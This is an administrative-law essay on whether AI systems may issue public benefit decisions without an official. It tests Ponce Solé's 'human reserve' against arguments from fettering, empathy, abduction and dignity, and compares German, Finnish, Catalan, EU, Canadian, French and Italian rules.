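Suppose the office pays a monthly supplement of 60 euros to tenants over 65 who have lived in the municipality for at least a year. This power is rule-bound, so if parliament has authorised it, a system can issue the award with no official taking part. The system would check the tenant's age and length of residence in the population register. Under the 2025 draft, the office could also use its data to tell tenants about the supplement before they applied, unless they objected.

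Refusals are harder to automate. Suppose a man claims to have lived in the municipality for three years, but the register shows that he moved there eight months ago. Article 82 of Spain's procedure act generally requires the office to hear him before it decides, although it can skip this step if it relies only on facts and arguments he supplied. That exception would not apply here because the office would be relying on the register. The office could therefore automate the awards but not this refusal, even though both involve the same rule-bound power.

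Suppose a tenant loses her housing allowance if her income averages more than 1,500 euros a month over three months. Payroll records show 4,800 euros for the period, or 1,600 a month. This power is rule-bound too, but the office would be taking away a benefit, so it has to hear her first. A system can detect the change, calculate the average and send her a notice of the proposed withdrawal. She replies that 600 euros was back pay for work she did the year before. If the law counts income when a person earns it, her average is 1,400 euros and she keeps the allowance. An official has to read and address her reply before the office decides.

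Ponce Solé argues that an appeal after a decision is no substitute for a hearing before it. He raises this objection to the EU's travel authorisation system for visitors who do not need a visa. The system's regulation entitles rejected applicants to a notice, reasons and an appeal, but not to a hearing before the refusal, which he considers a breach of Article 41 of the EU Charter.

His wording creates a practical difficulty. If the office sends out 60 such notices and 40 people do not reply, an official would still have to decide all 60 cases, because in the 2024 article the duty to offer a hearing prevents full automation whether or not anyone answers. A narrower rule would let the system issue the withdrawals in the 40 cases without a reply. That would save work, and an official with no reply to read has little to add to the calculation. But people may also fail to respond because they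 cannot find old records or have not understood what the authority wants, as happened under Robodebt, and an official could at least telephone some of them.

The third decision is the hardship waiver for the woman who nursed her mother. The office has to judge whether her situation counts as special hardship and then whether to pay. This clearly falls within the reserve, so an official must decide. The system may still find the letter about her mother, list similar cases and draft a decision.

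Under the reserve, a system may neither grant nor refuse exceptions automatically. The office could not program the system to waive the residence rule for everyone less than a month short, because no official would have considered the individual cases. Parliament could enact the same exception, and a system could then apply it because it would be a rule with a fixed outcome.

How the law words the waiver also affects ordinary refusals, and can determine how many cases an official sees. If the office must consider hardship on its own initiative, every refusal for insufficient residence is also a decision not to use the waiver, so the system cannot issue any of them alone. If the law makes hardship a separate request, the reserve does not stop the system from issuing the first refusal alone where no hearing is due, but the woman has to know that she can ask for the waiver.

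Orlando gives a similar example, in which an algorithm rejects a request for social assistance on a formal criterion and ignores a medical emergency. The example supports a human reserve only if the law allows somebody to take the emergency into account. Otherwise, an official would also have to refuse the request, however sympathetic she was.

The reserve need not require many staff. If 400 of the day's 500 decisions were awards of the supplement, 60 were proposed withdrawals and 40 were hardship requests, officials would have to decide only the last two groups, 100 cases in all. At ten minutes each, that would take about 17 hours, or a little over two officials instead of the ten or eleven needed to review everything. The estimate assumes that officials decide the cases themselves and don't just sign the system's drafts. The 2025 draft separately requires supervision to be more than a formality.

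### Other uses of the term

Ponce Solé cites Gallone's book alongside his own 2019 article as a source of the concept of a "human reserve". The two may not give the phrase the same scope, and even within Spain jurists use it differently.

In *Reserva de humanidad y administraciones públicas*, a set of slides from the Carlos III University of Madrid, Pedraza Córdoba takes the human reserve to mean using no automated systems in the decision process. Her scheme also includes three other arrangements. A person in the loop weighs the system's output as one piece of evidence, a person on the loop receives its recommendation, and where people are out of the loop, a human intervenes only on appeal. If an official decided the hardship waiver with the help of an AI summary, Ponce Solé would say the office had respected the reserve, while Pedraza Córdoba would class it as one of the other arrangements.

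Pedraza Córdoba also draws the constitutional boundary in a different place. She argues that people have a right to a decision that takes account of their particular circumstances when those circumstances prevent the automatic application of a rule. Her test depends on the individual case, whereas Ponce Solé's main test depends on the kind of power being exercised. For example, a refugee whose papers give only an estimated year of birth might apply for the supplement for tenants over 65. The power is rule-bound, so Ponce Solé's main test would leave the case to the system unless the office had to hear him. Pedraza Córdoba's principle would seem to entitle him to an individual decision. Her test protects people in unusual circumstances better, but it is harder to administer, because the office has to recognise an unusual case before it knows that the system is not allowed to decide it.

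Ponce Solé's own use of the term has become looser. According to Orlando, the 2024 book allows for a total reserve or a relative one, with exceptions that need not depend on discretion. His examples of existing reserves include a 2023 judgment of Germany's Constitutional Court against predictive policing without adequate legal rules, and he discusses the EU AI Act's restrictions on live facial recognition in public places under the same heading. Both fit his definition, since people have used the law to exclude AI from a field. But they do not keep a decision for an official the way the hardship waiver does. No police officer could compare every face in a crowded station with a database by hand, so a ban on live facial recognition mostly prevents the comparison rather than leaving it to an officer.

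## The arguments for reserving discretion to people, and the replies

Ponce Solé gives several arguments, some better than others, for keeping a decision like the hardship payment with an official. One is an objection to hand-written rules, and the rest are mainly objections to learned models.

### Fettering

An authority fetters a discretionary power when it unlawfully ties the power in advance to a fixed rule, so that nobody considers the individual case. The argument assumes that a statute granting discretion obliges the authority to consider each applicant's circumstances. A program with written rules fixes in advance which circumstances count and how much, so an authority that lets the program decide alone has not used its discretion, however sensible the rules are.

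The leading English case is *British Oxygen v Board of Trade*, which the House of Lords decided in 1970. The Board could pay grants towards new equipment, but refused them for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The company lost. The judges held that anyone with a statutory discretion must not "shut his ears" to an application, but that an authority with many similar applications may adopt a policy so precise that it amounts to a rule, as long as it will still listen to someone with something new to say.

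Paul Craig, the English administrative lawyer on whom Ponce Solé relies here, adds a principle of consistency. The law presumes that an authority will follow its own policy. If it departs from the policy, it must have good reasons and give them to the applicant. Craig thinks AI systems fit badly with the duty to consider each case because they tend towards uniform results, especially where an authority relies on one exclusively or without reflection.

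Spanish courts have said much less about this. Ponce Solé's one example, which did not involve AI, is an October 2015 Supreme Court ruling on medicine prices. A statute had given the authorities discretion in revising the prices of certain products, but a government decree made the revision automatic, based on a single parameter. The court annulled that part of the decree because it contradicted the statute, so the ruling does not settle what would happen if parliament itself set an automatic formula.

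Eduardo Gamero Casado, whom Ponce Solé quotes at length, sees no doctrinal bar to automating discretionary powers unless legislation expressly forbids it. Discretion exists so that an authority can adapt to circumstances, and he thinks a system with well-chosen parameters is sometimes the best way to do this. For example, the benefits office could program its system with 30 recognised grounds for hardship, including the care of a sick relative. The system would identify the woman's reason for arriving two weeks late more reliably than a tired official with a minute per file.

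This reply works only for circumstances that somebody foresaw, so it does not help an applicant whose case falls outside the 30 grounds. However, the office could meet the *British Oxygen* condition without having an official decide every case, by letting the program apply the 30 grounds and sending an official the file of anyone who writes that none of them fits. The Estonian lawyer Ivo Pilving reached a similar position on a 2022 bill that would have let authorities automate discretion through internal guidelines. He thought the program's answer could only be provisional, and that the authority must be able, and obliged, to depart from it when fairness requires. The objection to fettering therefore justifies sending unforeseen cases to an official, but not the whole reserve, which would also forbid the office to grant routine waivers on the 30 grounds automatically.

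Covilla (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion*, suggests that learned models fetter discretion less because they update themselves with new data, much as people learn from experience. This is unconvincing because the model applies the same weights to everyone between updates, and an update adds other people's cases rather than this applicant's reasons. Large language models are a more serious problem for Ponce Solé. One of them can read the letter about the woman's mother even though no programmer foresaw it, so he needs his other arguments to object to such a system.

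### Empathy

An authority has to weigh the applicant's situation, among other factors, including poverty, disability or an honest mistake on a form. Ponce Solé argues that nobody can understand that situation properly without empathy, and that machines have none because they do not fall ill, grow old or die. On this view, a system that decides alone leaves out a factor the law requires the authority to weigh.

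He distinguishes empathy from sympathy. An empathetic official sees how things look from the applicant's side without necessarily taking her side, and he thinks this makes the official more impartial. In support, he cites the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who argued in *Descartes' Error* (1994) that people need emotion to reason well. He also cites Joseph Weizenbaum, who designed the first chatbot, Eliza, in 1966. Eliza played a therapist, and people came to trust it, including Weizenbaum's secretary. In 1976 Weizenbaum warned against giving machines any work that needs real empathy, such as a judge's or a police officer's.

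The argument is weakest where it moves from knowing a person's situation to sharing it. The office has to take the mother's illness into account, but the law does not obviously require anyone to feel something about it. An official whose own parents are healthy can still apply the hardship clause properly. Ponce Solé first defines empathy as the ability to understand other people and adapt to them, then adds the sharing of feelings. If the first part is enough, a system that reliably identified the letter and gave it proper weight might meet the legal requirement.

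Ranchordás (2022), in *Empathy in the Digital Administrative State*, defines administrative empathy as a duty to gather different perspectives on what citizens need and to keep their dealings with government meaningful and inclusive. This duty requires no feeling. Authorities carry out much of it before any decision, when they choose whether to automate a service and how to design its forms. They carry out the rest afterwards, by letting people correct mistakes made in good faith. Ranchordás says expressly that she does not want individualised justice or regular exceptions. She makes a strong case for usable forms and second chances, but gives little support to a rule that only officials may exercise discretion.

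In *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, Coglianese (2021) accepts that empathy matters but rejects a right to a human decision, since many human decisions are not empathetic. He proposes a right to human empathy instead. Systems would decide, and officials would use the time saved to listen, explain and help. He cites a finding that US federal employees spend only 2 per cent of their time communicating with people outside their agencies, so there is room for more of this. But an official who listens to the woman's account of her mother's illness and cannot change the refusal offers only consolation. If the official can reopen the case, a person is again deciding the cases that depend on an applicant's circumstances, which is close to what Ponce Solé wanted.

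In a 2025 paper, Dariya Ovsyannikova, Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and Michael Inzlicht asked 556 people to rate written replies to descriptions of personal experiences. Participants rated the AI's replies as more compassionate than those of selected people, including trained crisis responders, even when they knew which replies the AI had written. Also in 2025, Matan Rubin and colleagues ran nine studies in which more than 6,000 participants received AI-written replies but were told different things about who had written them. Participants found the replies more empathetic and supportive when they believed a human had written them.

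The first result makes it hard to claim that a machine cannot write in a way that strikes people as understanding. It does not show that a machine feels anything, and Ponce Solé had already allowed that machines can imitate empathy, which he finds even more chilling. Eliza's users also credited a simple program with understanding it did not have. Neither team studied official decisions, and a compassionate letter of refusal still leaves the woman without her rent. The second result suggests that people value the belief that somebody cares about them, and an office cannot honestly give them that belief through a machine. This supports Coglianese's right to human contact more than it supports requiring a person to make the decision.

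### Abduction

Deduction applies a rule to a case, and induction generalises from many cases. Abduction, which the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described in the nineteenth century, starts from a puzzling fact and guesses at an explanation. Suppose the woman's lease began a full year before her application, but the population register shows that she moved in two weeks after the lease began. The file also contains a hospital letter about her mother covering those two weeks. An official might guess that she had stayed away to nurse her mother, and phone her to ask.

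Ponce Solé argues that good decisions need guesses of this kind. He says that programs with written rules use deduction and learned models use induction, but neither makes abductive inferences, so neither should decide alone where judgement is needed. He quotes the computer scientist Erik Larson, who thinks that such guesses draw on lived experience that nobody yet knows how to mechanise. Ponce Solé adds that learned models favour the status quo because they predict from past events, while people and circumstances change.

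Covilla replies that discretion often requires no causal explanation. His example is a local health authority choosing which fruit vendors to inspect. An official may go by past violations, a hunch or the memory of walking past a stall, and a model trained on earlier inspections could choose at least as well. He agrees that full automation is unsuitable where the decision-maker has to work out causes from the particular context. But selection can do more harm than he suggests when he says that choosing one shop over another does not affect the owner's rights. The Dutch childcare model also only selected files for checking, and for many families the harm started with that selection.

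Language models have also made the factual premise much harder to defend. In 2023, Maksym Del and Mark Fishel tested models on 191 detective stories in which the reader has to name the culprit. GPT-4, then the leading model, solved 38 per cent, so Ponce Solé's doubts were reasonable when he wrote. Doctors do something very like abduction when they infer a disease from symptoms. In 2025, a Microsoft team led by Harsha Nori tested diagnosis on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in which the solver had to ask questions and order tests before naming the disease. The team's system, built on a commercial language model, was right in 80 per cent of cases, compared with 20 per cent for a group of experienced doctors.

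The comparison favoured the system, because the doctors had to work without colleagues, reference books or internet searches, and because the cases came from a medical journal, which prints unusual cases with known answers. It still shows a machine forming and testing explanations for puzzling facts. A critic could reply that this is not real abduction because the process inside the machine is different, but it is unclear why that should matter to a court, whose task is to check whether the office considered the relevant facts.

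Another weakness appears when ordinary people supply the facts. In a randomised study first released in 2025, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios to work through. On their own, the language models named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than the control group. Some left out important details, and some missed the right answer when the model gave it. An applicant may likewise never mention her mother, because the form did not ask and she does not know it matters. A good official might notice the gap in the dates and telephone her. A system could do the same if its designers told it to look for gaps, but a high score on complete files is no evidence that it would.

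Abduction is the least useful of Ponce Solé's arguments. Even if machines could not guess at explanations, the argument would draw the boundary in the wrong place. By his own account, finding out what happened is a question of fact, not an exercise of discretion. Machines would be just as unfit for rule-bound decisions with incomplete evidence, some of which the reserve would leave to them. And once the office knows why the woman arrived late, no further explanation will settle whether two weeks at a parent's bedside count as special hardship.

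### Hearings, reasons and black boxes

To justify a discretionary decision, an authority must give the facts, the law and the grounds for choosing one lawful outcome over another. Ponce Solé argues that a learned model cannot do this, because nobody can follow the steps from the case file to the output. Explaining how the model works would not help, because "applicants with this profile usually manage" is not a legal ground for refusing a hardship payment. A decision without such grounds is arbitrary, and Article 9.3 of the Spanish Constitution prohibits arbitrariness.

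Coglianese compares algorithms with thermometers. An inspector who fines a food company for storing food too warm does not have to explain how the thermometer works, only that it is accurate. An authority could similarly state what its algorithm is for and what data it uses, and show that it meets its objective at least as well as the existing process. This works well where a measurement or a later event reveals errors, but there is no such check for decisions about special hardship. The office could have officials decide a random sample in parallel and ask a panel of experts to study the disagreements, as Coglianese suggests for validation. But that would measure how closely the system's decisions match those of the officials, and his own figures show that decisions can vary widely from one official to another.

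In a 2011 study of one US Social Security office, the 15 most active judges granted anywhere from under 10 per cent to over 90 per cent of disability claims. Given the same 100 files, a judge who granted 10 per cent and one who granted 90 per cent would disagree on at least 80. The judges do not seem to have been given identical files, so differences between their cases may explain part of the spread, but a gap that wide is hard to attribute to the claimants alone. Coglianese and Alicia Lai argued in 2022 that critics should compare algorithms with the people who actually decide, who are also opaque, biased and inconsistent. Ponce Solé accepts much of this, and lists less bias and less unwanted variation among the possible benefits of AI.

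This kind of inconsistency is not part of good discretion, because the result depends on which official handles the case and not on the applicant's circumstances. An office can reduce it without automating the decision. It can have two officials decide the same sample of cases, publish guidance where they differ, and use software to warn an official when her colleagues usually decide otherwise. A single automated system would be more uniform, but if its definition of hardship were too narrow, it would apply that definition to every applicant.

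Huergo Lora (2024), in *Inteligencia artificial y administraciones públicas*, challenges the black-box premise from another side, arguing that the human mind is itself a black box, much harder to decipher than any AI system. In his account, officials with discretion often choose an outcome first, sometimes for political or career reasons, and then look for legal arguments to support it. During the pandemic, one Spanish region restricted bars and restaurants while another kept them open, and each could justify its choice. Courts review the justification but have little hope of discovering the decision-maker's real motives. He also points out that judges already rely on rival experts to decide construction and medical disputes, where an expert's eloquence can matter more than being right.

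This is a fair answer to anyone who demands more transparency from a machine than any official can offer. It is less helpful on the duty to hear, which requires somebody or something to respond when the tenant with 600 euros of back pay explains her payslips. A language model can now write such a response, so Ponce Solé's claim that AI cannot justify a decision needs narrowing, but the reasons the model states may have nothing to do with the result. Huergo Lora could have added that the office can test whether software takes the tenant's explanation into account, by running the same file a hundred times with it and a hundred times without it to see whether the outcome changes. The office cannot do that with an official, who remembers the first reading.

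Such a test would show whether a hearing made a difference, but not whether a person is entitled to have another person listen. Ponce Solé reads the right to a hearing as requiring a human to consider the objections, while Covilla would let applicants tell the system which points they want it to consider and bring in an official for those it cannot handle. They disagree about what the law means by "hearing", which a better model cannot resolve. Covilla would in any case not automate decisions that could harm someone's rights, and he wants people to decide every administrative appeal. Human appeals are worth having, but Michigan's fraud findings showed that they are a weak safeguard when few people appeal.

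### What better systems would change

Because Ponce Solé ties his claims to the technology of 2023, he has to give some of them up as it changes. The abduction argument has already lost most of its factual basis, as has his claim that a system cannot answer objections in words. The empathy argument is now weaker wherever it depends on how a response reads, but not where it depends on real feeling. By his own standards, even the argument from real feeling may not hold permanently. In 2019 Damasio and Kingson Man suggested that a machine that had to keep itself in working order, as a body does, might develop something like feelings, though Ponce Solé treats this as no more than a hypothesis.

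An argument from dignity applies however capable machines are. In *El humanismo del derecho administrativo de nuestro tiempo*, Vaquer Caballería (2023) starts from Article 10 of the Spanish Constitution, which makes human dignity a foundation of the political order. Spain's Constitutional Court has taken this to mean that the state must treat a person as a free and responsible member of a legal community, and not as a mere object of public power. Vaquer Caballería describes automated administrative action as "literally inhuman". On this view, even a system that never made a mistake could leave an applicant feeling that the state had treated her as an object.

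The threat to dignity does not match the division between rule-bound and discretionary powers. Few pensioners would feel degraded by a computer that added 60 euros a month to their income. Automatically withdrawing a housing allowance, also a rule-bound decision, may be far more humiliating than refusing a small discretionary grant. Dignity is therefore a reason to keep people involved when much is at stake for the person affected, even if the law leaves little or no choice. Vaquer Caballería does not oppose automation. He expects large gains in high-volume, rule-bound work and says that the harm depends on how authorities use it. He also insists that officials' feelings have a proper place in personal services such as teaching and care for the elderly, where trust is part of the service, but a benefits decision is only partly like these services.

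Huergo Lora makes a stronger argument, although Ponce Solé counts him as an opponent. Ponce Solé quotes him as accepting in 2023 that AI could, in theory, be used where an authority has discretion. By 2024 Huergo Lora was calling its use for final decisions "very questionable". He makes an exception for legal concepts that are themselves predictions, such as risk, and does not object to AI in preparatory steps such as choosing whom to inspect. He also sees a limit that no improvement in technology will remove. A model can estimate how many infections a region would prevent by closing its bars and how much the closure would cost, but it cannot determine which matters more. Somebody has to decide that before software can calculate what follows from the choice.

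One objection is that someone could make the value choice once, when setting up the system. Coglianese regards this as an advantage, because a learning algorithm needs a mathematically stated goal, which may push legislators to be clearer about what they want. For many benefits he is probably right. But a legislature that writes a hardship clause has usually decided that it cannot rank all the considerations in advance, and wants someone to weigh them in each case. An office that fixes the ranking in software is fettering its discretion. Together, the need for a value choice and the rule against fettering support the human reserve better than the arguments from empathy or abduction, and neither depends on the technology of 2023.

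If the office asked a language model whether the woman's case is one of special hardship, the answer would fit her case and nobody would have fixed it beforehand. But it would still reflect priorities that came largely from the developer's training and the office's instructions. Parliament would not have chosen those priorities, and the office might not know what they were. They would also affect all 40 of the day's hardship requests, while one official's peculiar views affect only the files on her desk. Parliament could still decide to accept this and lift the reserve.

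### The official who always agrees

The reserve also has an internal problem, because it lets AI support the decisions it keeps for officials. Suppose the system at the benefits office reads the 40 hardship requests, recommends an outcome for each and drafts the reasons, and the official signs all 40. The office has respected the reserve, since no decision was fully automated. But nobody weighed the woman's circumstances, imagined her position or considered what she had written. If Ponce Solé's arguments are good, they count against this arrangement as much as against full automation.

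Huergo Lora thinks it makes no legal difference whether a language model or a junior colleague wrote the text of a decision, because the text counts only once the competent official adopts it. A court may keep two templates for a routine application, one to grant it and one to refuse, and the judge decides the application by choosing between them. But he assumes that the official has already chosen the outcome when she asks for the draft, so his argument does not apply if she asks the system what the outcome should be.

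One solution is therefore to limit the kind of support. The system could find documents, check dates, calculate the rent and, once the official has decided, write up her reasons. It would not be allowed to recommend whether to pay. This is stricter than Ponce Solé's proposal, but it follows from his arguments and fits the experimental results on showing people a recommendation first. The permitted support could still influence the decision, because a list of "similar cases" that all ended in refusal is close to a recommendation, and a summary may leave out the mother's letter. The official would have to read at least the applicant's own statement in full, and record her provisional decision and main reason before seeing anything that points to an outcome.

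Courts could also use the law on fettering. An official who never departs from a system's recommendations has fettered her discretion as much as one who never departs from a written policy, and Craig's warning about unreflective reliance on an algorithm already applies to her. An applicant would have to prove the fettering, though, and agreement alone is weak evidence because the recommendations may simply be right.

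A long unbroken run of agreement is better evidence. At 40 requests a day, the office decides 800 in a month of 20 working days. Suppose a careful official would independently agree with 99 per cent of the recommendations, a generous assumption when two careful officials can lawfully differ. If her judgements are independent from case to case, the chance that she would agree with all 800 is about 1 in 3,000. An office with such a record should have to explain it. But an office could easily defeat a fixed test of this kind by changing a few decisions each month, so a court would also need to look at the individual file. If the reasons for refusing the woman never mention her mother, although her letter was in the file, the court should not uphold the decision just because an official signed it.

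## Laws that keep decisions for people

Several countries have rules on which decisions a system may issue alone, but they use different tests. Some rules depend on the kind of power the authority is exercising, and others on the effect on the person, the severity of that effect or the technology inside the system. The benefits office's three decisions show how much the choice of test matters: the 60-euro supplement for older tenants, the withdrawal of a housing allowance from the tenant who had received back pay, and the hardship waiver for the woman who nursed her mother.

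### The kind of power

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, is the closest of these laws to the human reserve. Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz* reproduces the section, which allows full automation only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor room for appraisal. In German law, an authority has discretion when it can choose what to do once the legal conditions are met. It has room for appraisal (*Beurteilungsspielraum*) when courts largely accept its own judgement of whether those conditions are met, as they do in a few fields such as the marking of state examinations.

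Section 35a does not authorise any automated decision, so another law has to do that for each field. For example, Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* allows the regional broadcaster to issue notices for Germany's broadcasting fee with no official taking part, again only where it has no discretion or room for appraisal. The law sets the fee that households owe, so an ordinary notice requires no judgment.

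The 60-euro supplement would pass this test once a law authorised its automation. The hardship waiver would fail if the statute provided that the office "may" pay. If it provided that the office "shall" pay in cases of special hardship, the waiver could pass, because German courts usually treat a vague term like "special hardship" as a legal question that they can review in full. The office would then have no room for appraisal, and the wording of section 35a would not prevent a system from deciding the woman's case. Ponce Solé would still reserve the decision for an official.

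The two approaches also differ on hearings. Ponce Solé holds that a compulsory hearing prevents full automation. Section 28 of the German act allows an authority to skip the hearing when it issues decisions by automatic means. If a person has supplied important facts that the automatic process would miss, the authority must still consider them, but a tenant who does not know about a planned withdrawal has little reason to supply any.

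A German housing-allowance office would not apply section 35a, because the allowance belongs to social law. Guckelberger (2024), in *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen*, points out that social law uses the same test as the tax code, which sends a case to an official only if there is a reason. Both codes let the authority decide whether to automate, and neither expressly bars automating discretionary decisions. Most German states have copied section 35a for their own general administration, but income tax and social benefits, which produce enormous numbers of decisions, fall under the looser test.

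That test works well if something brings the unusual case to an official's attention. The woman's letter should do so, provided the system treats a letter about her mother as a reason to stop. A legal monograph published by Duncker & Humblot defends a similar but more general test, under which automation is in principle lawful even where an authority has leeway, and becomes unlawful only when special circumstances may need to be weighed. This test is hard to reconcile with the wording of section 35a. It would allow routine waivers to be automated, but the office would have to detect the special circumstances before anyone had read the file.

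Catalonia's Law 26/2010 limits automation according to how an act can be programmed, rather than the kind of power being exercised. Article 44.2 lets an authority automate only those acts that it can adopt through programming based on objective criteria and parameters. The supplement easily meets this test. The waiver is less clear, because every item on a checklist of 30 recognised grounds might be objective even though the checklist fetters the office's discretion. The text does not settle whether a learned model's weights meet the test. The weights are numbers and apply equally to everyone, but no official chose them as criteria, and legislators in 2010 were probably thinking of written rules.

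Finland amended its Administrative Procedure Act in 2023 to deal with cases that mix rules and judgement. An authority may issue an automated decision if it has determined beforehand that nothing in the case needs individual consideration, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. The system must apply processing rules that people wrote in advance, so decisions cannot come from a model that derives its rules from past cases.

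The Finnish approach divides the work sensibly. An official could find that the woman's two weeks at her mother's bedside counted as special hardship, and the system could then calculate the allowance and issue the decision. A person who receives an automated decision must also generally be able to ask for a free reconsideration, which the authority cannot automate. The weakness is that the authority decides in advance what needs individual consideration. If nobody thought of applicants who were away nursing a parent, the system may refuse the woman as an ordinary case.

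### The effect on the person

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, whether the power is rule-bound or discretionary. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities give the grant or denial of housing benefit as an example of a legal effect. The article therefore covers all three of the office's decisions if no official takes part, including the award of the supplement, even though the pensioner presumably welcomes it.

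Under the article's three exceptions, an organisation may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. In practice, a benefits office needs a law that authorises the automation. The contract exception rarely helps because a statutory allowance isn't a contract, and consent is rarely free because an applicant who needs rent money and has only one office to ask can hardly refuse.

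That law must include suitable measures to protect the person's rights and interests, but the legislature chooses them. For decisions based on a contract or consent, the article requires that the person at least be able to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Someone applying to a public authority may therefore have a less definite guarantee than someone applying for an online loan, unless national law specifies similar safeguards.

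Article 22 also restricts automated decisions based on sensitive data, such as health data. These decisions require suitable safeguards and either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. This restriction could block some automated hardship waivers even if a statute allowed them in general. For example, the hospital letter in the woman's file contains health data about her mother, and a system that approved the waiver because of the letter would be relying on that data.

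### When a score is already the decision

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice limited the ability of organisations to avoid Article 22 by having a person sign off on an automated decision. The case, C-634/21, concerned SCHUFA, a large German credit-scoring company. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to explain its data and erase what was wrong. It told her in broad terms how scoring worked, but treated the weights as a trade secret and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

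The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. If only the bank's refusal had counted, the woman would have had no protection, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, claimed it had made no decision. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person never invokes it.

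Suppose a vendor scores each hardship request from 0 to 100, and officials refuse almost everyone below 40. An official signs every decision. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the vendor's score may already be the decision, in which case it needs one of the three exceptions. This reasoning is the best legal answer so far to the problem of officials who always agree with the score, because the court looks at what determines the outcome, regardless of who formally adopts it.

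Proving that an authority draws strongly on a score is harder, because officials may often agree with a system even when they never see its output, as in Dane County. The ruling does not require an authority to test for this by hiding the score in some cases and comparing the decisions, and applicants cannot run such a test themselves.

SCHUFA involved two separate organisations, whereas many public offices calculate their own scores. The gap that worried the court is smaller there, since the applicant can ask a single body about both the score and the refusal. The risk that a nominal human decision conceals an automated one is the same, however, and a public authority cannot assume that it falls outside Article 22 because it both calculates the score and makes the decision. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the ruling later that month to the public employment service's score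 for jobseekers' prospects, and required a closer examination of how far the score determined what advisers did.

### Attempts to amend Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The new text would have turned the article's three exceptions into conditions under which organisations may make automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital-rights groups, objected that this moved the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

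The member states were also reluctant. Their first compromise appeared to drop the change to the article's structure, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A May draft from the Council of the EU (2026), where the governments negotiate, again used the language of a right. It also appeared to keep the clarification that, for contracts, an organisation may automate a decision even if a human could have taken it. In June, the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) listed the proposed GDPR simplifications without mentioning Article 22, and warned against substantive revision of the regulation's core principles.

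The Council of the EU announced its negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). On 24 November, Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) explained that negotiations could begin only once the European Parliament had adopted its own position. Article 22 was therefore still unamended at that date. The EU adopted the AI part of the package earlier, on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*.

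The clarification on contracts would make little difference to the benefits office, which relies on authorisation by law. Changing Article 22 from a prohibition to a permission could matter more, because courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly. A judge unsure whether an old, general statute authorises a particular system might decide differently if the article no longer began with a right.

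### How serious the decision is

The June 2025 version of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires more human involvement as the possible harm increases. It binds federal departments and covers both systems that support officials and systems that decide alone. Before using such a system, a department answers a long questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. It includes questions about whether the clients are especially vulnerable, whether the stakes are high and whether the algorithm is hard to explain. The score places the system in one of four levels.

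| Level | Share of the maximum impact score | Likely effects | Who may take the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Little or none, brief and reversible | The system |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | The system |
| III | 51–75% | High, lasting and hard to reverse | A person |
| IV | Over 75% | Very high, permanent and irreversible | A person |

The 60-euro supplement would probably fall in one of the two lower levels. Withdrawing a housing allowance could reach Level III, because a tenant who loses her flat may not get it back even if the office later repays her. A person would then have to make the final decision, even though the power is rule-bound. This requirement fits the argument from dignity better than the German test does. The directive would also let a system make a small discretionary grant alone, which Ponce Solé would forbid.

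The scoring has a weakness at the boundary between Levels II and III. Departments also earn points on the questionnaire for safeguards, such as consulting experts and testing the data for bias. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of those points may deduct 15 per cent from its impact score. A system that scores 58 per cent before the deduction drops to about 49 per cent, which is Level II. A person then no longer has to take the final decision, even though the safeguards, however real, do not make a decision such as an eviction easier to reverse.

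Departments complete the questionnaire themselves and have an obvious interest in a low result. They also score the system as a whole, even though one system may handle both a trivial adjustment and the loss of someone's home. An average across the two would hide the serious cases that the higher levels are meant for. The benefits office could avoid this by assessing awards and withdrawals as separate systems.

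### The technology

In June 2018, France's Constitutional Council reviewed a law that let authorities make decisions about individuals solely on the basis of an algorithm. It upheld the law but ruled that an authority may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation. The authority must also understand the algorithm well enough to explain to the person affected, in detail and intelligibly, how it was applied to them.

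The ban on self-revision is narrower than a ban on machine learning. Suppose the benefits office trains a model on past hardship cases every January, has an official approve the new version and leaves it unchanged for the rest of the year. The ban would not apply, because the model learned its rules from data but those rules do not change without validation. Most large language models also keep fixed weights while in use.

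The duty to explain is the greater obstacle. An office can show a pensioner how her age and date of registration led to the supplement. It would struggle to give the woman a detailed and faithful account of how a neural network weighed her letter. The French condition therefore restricts automation mainly by requiring an explanation, and it applies to a frozen model as much as to one that keeps learning. It protects people less when an official takes the decision, because the algorithm is then no longer the decision's only basis.

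Italy's Law 132/2025, in force since October 2025, is stricter about AI and does not distinguish between rule-bound and discretionary powers. Article 14 allows public authorities to use AI only as a tool to support their decisions, and leaves the power to decide with a person. An Italian office therefore could not let an AI system decide on its own to award even the supplement.

An ordinary program might still do so. The Italian law uses the definition of AI in the EU's AI Act, which is not meant to cover systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. An office could automate the supplement with a few lines of conventional code, but it would need an official if it used a language model. That is a good incentive to use conventional code for a rule as simple as an age limit. The definition is harder to apply when a language model extracts the facts from an applicant's papers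 and conventional code then makes the decision. If the model misreads the date on a lease, the code will apply the rule to the wrong date.

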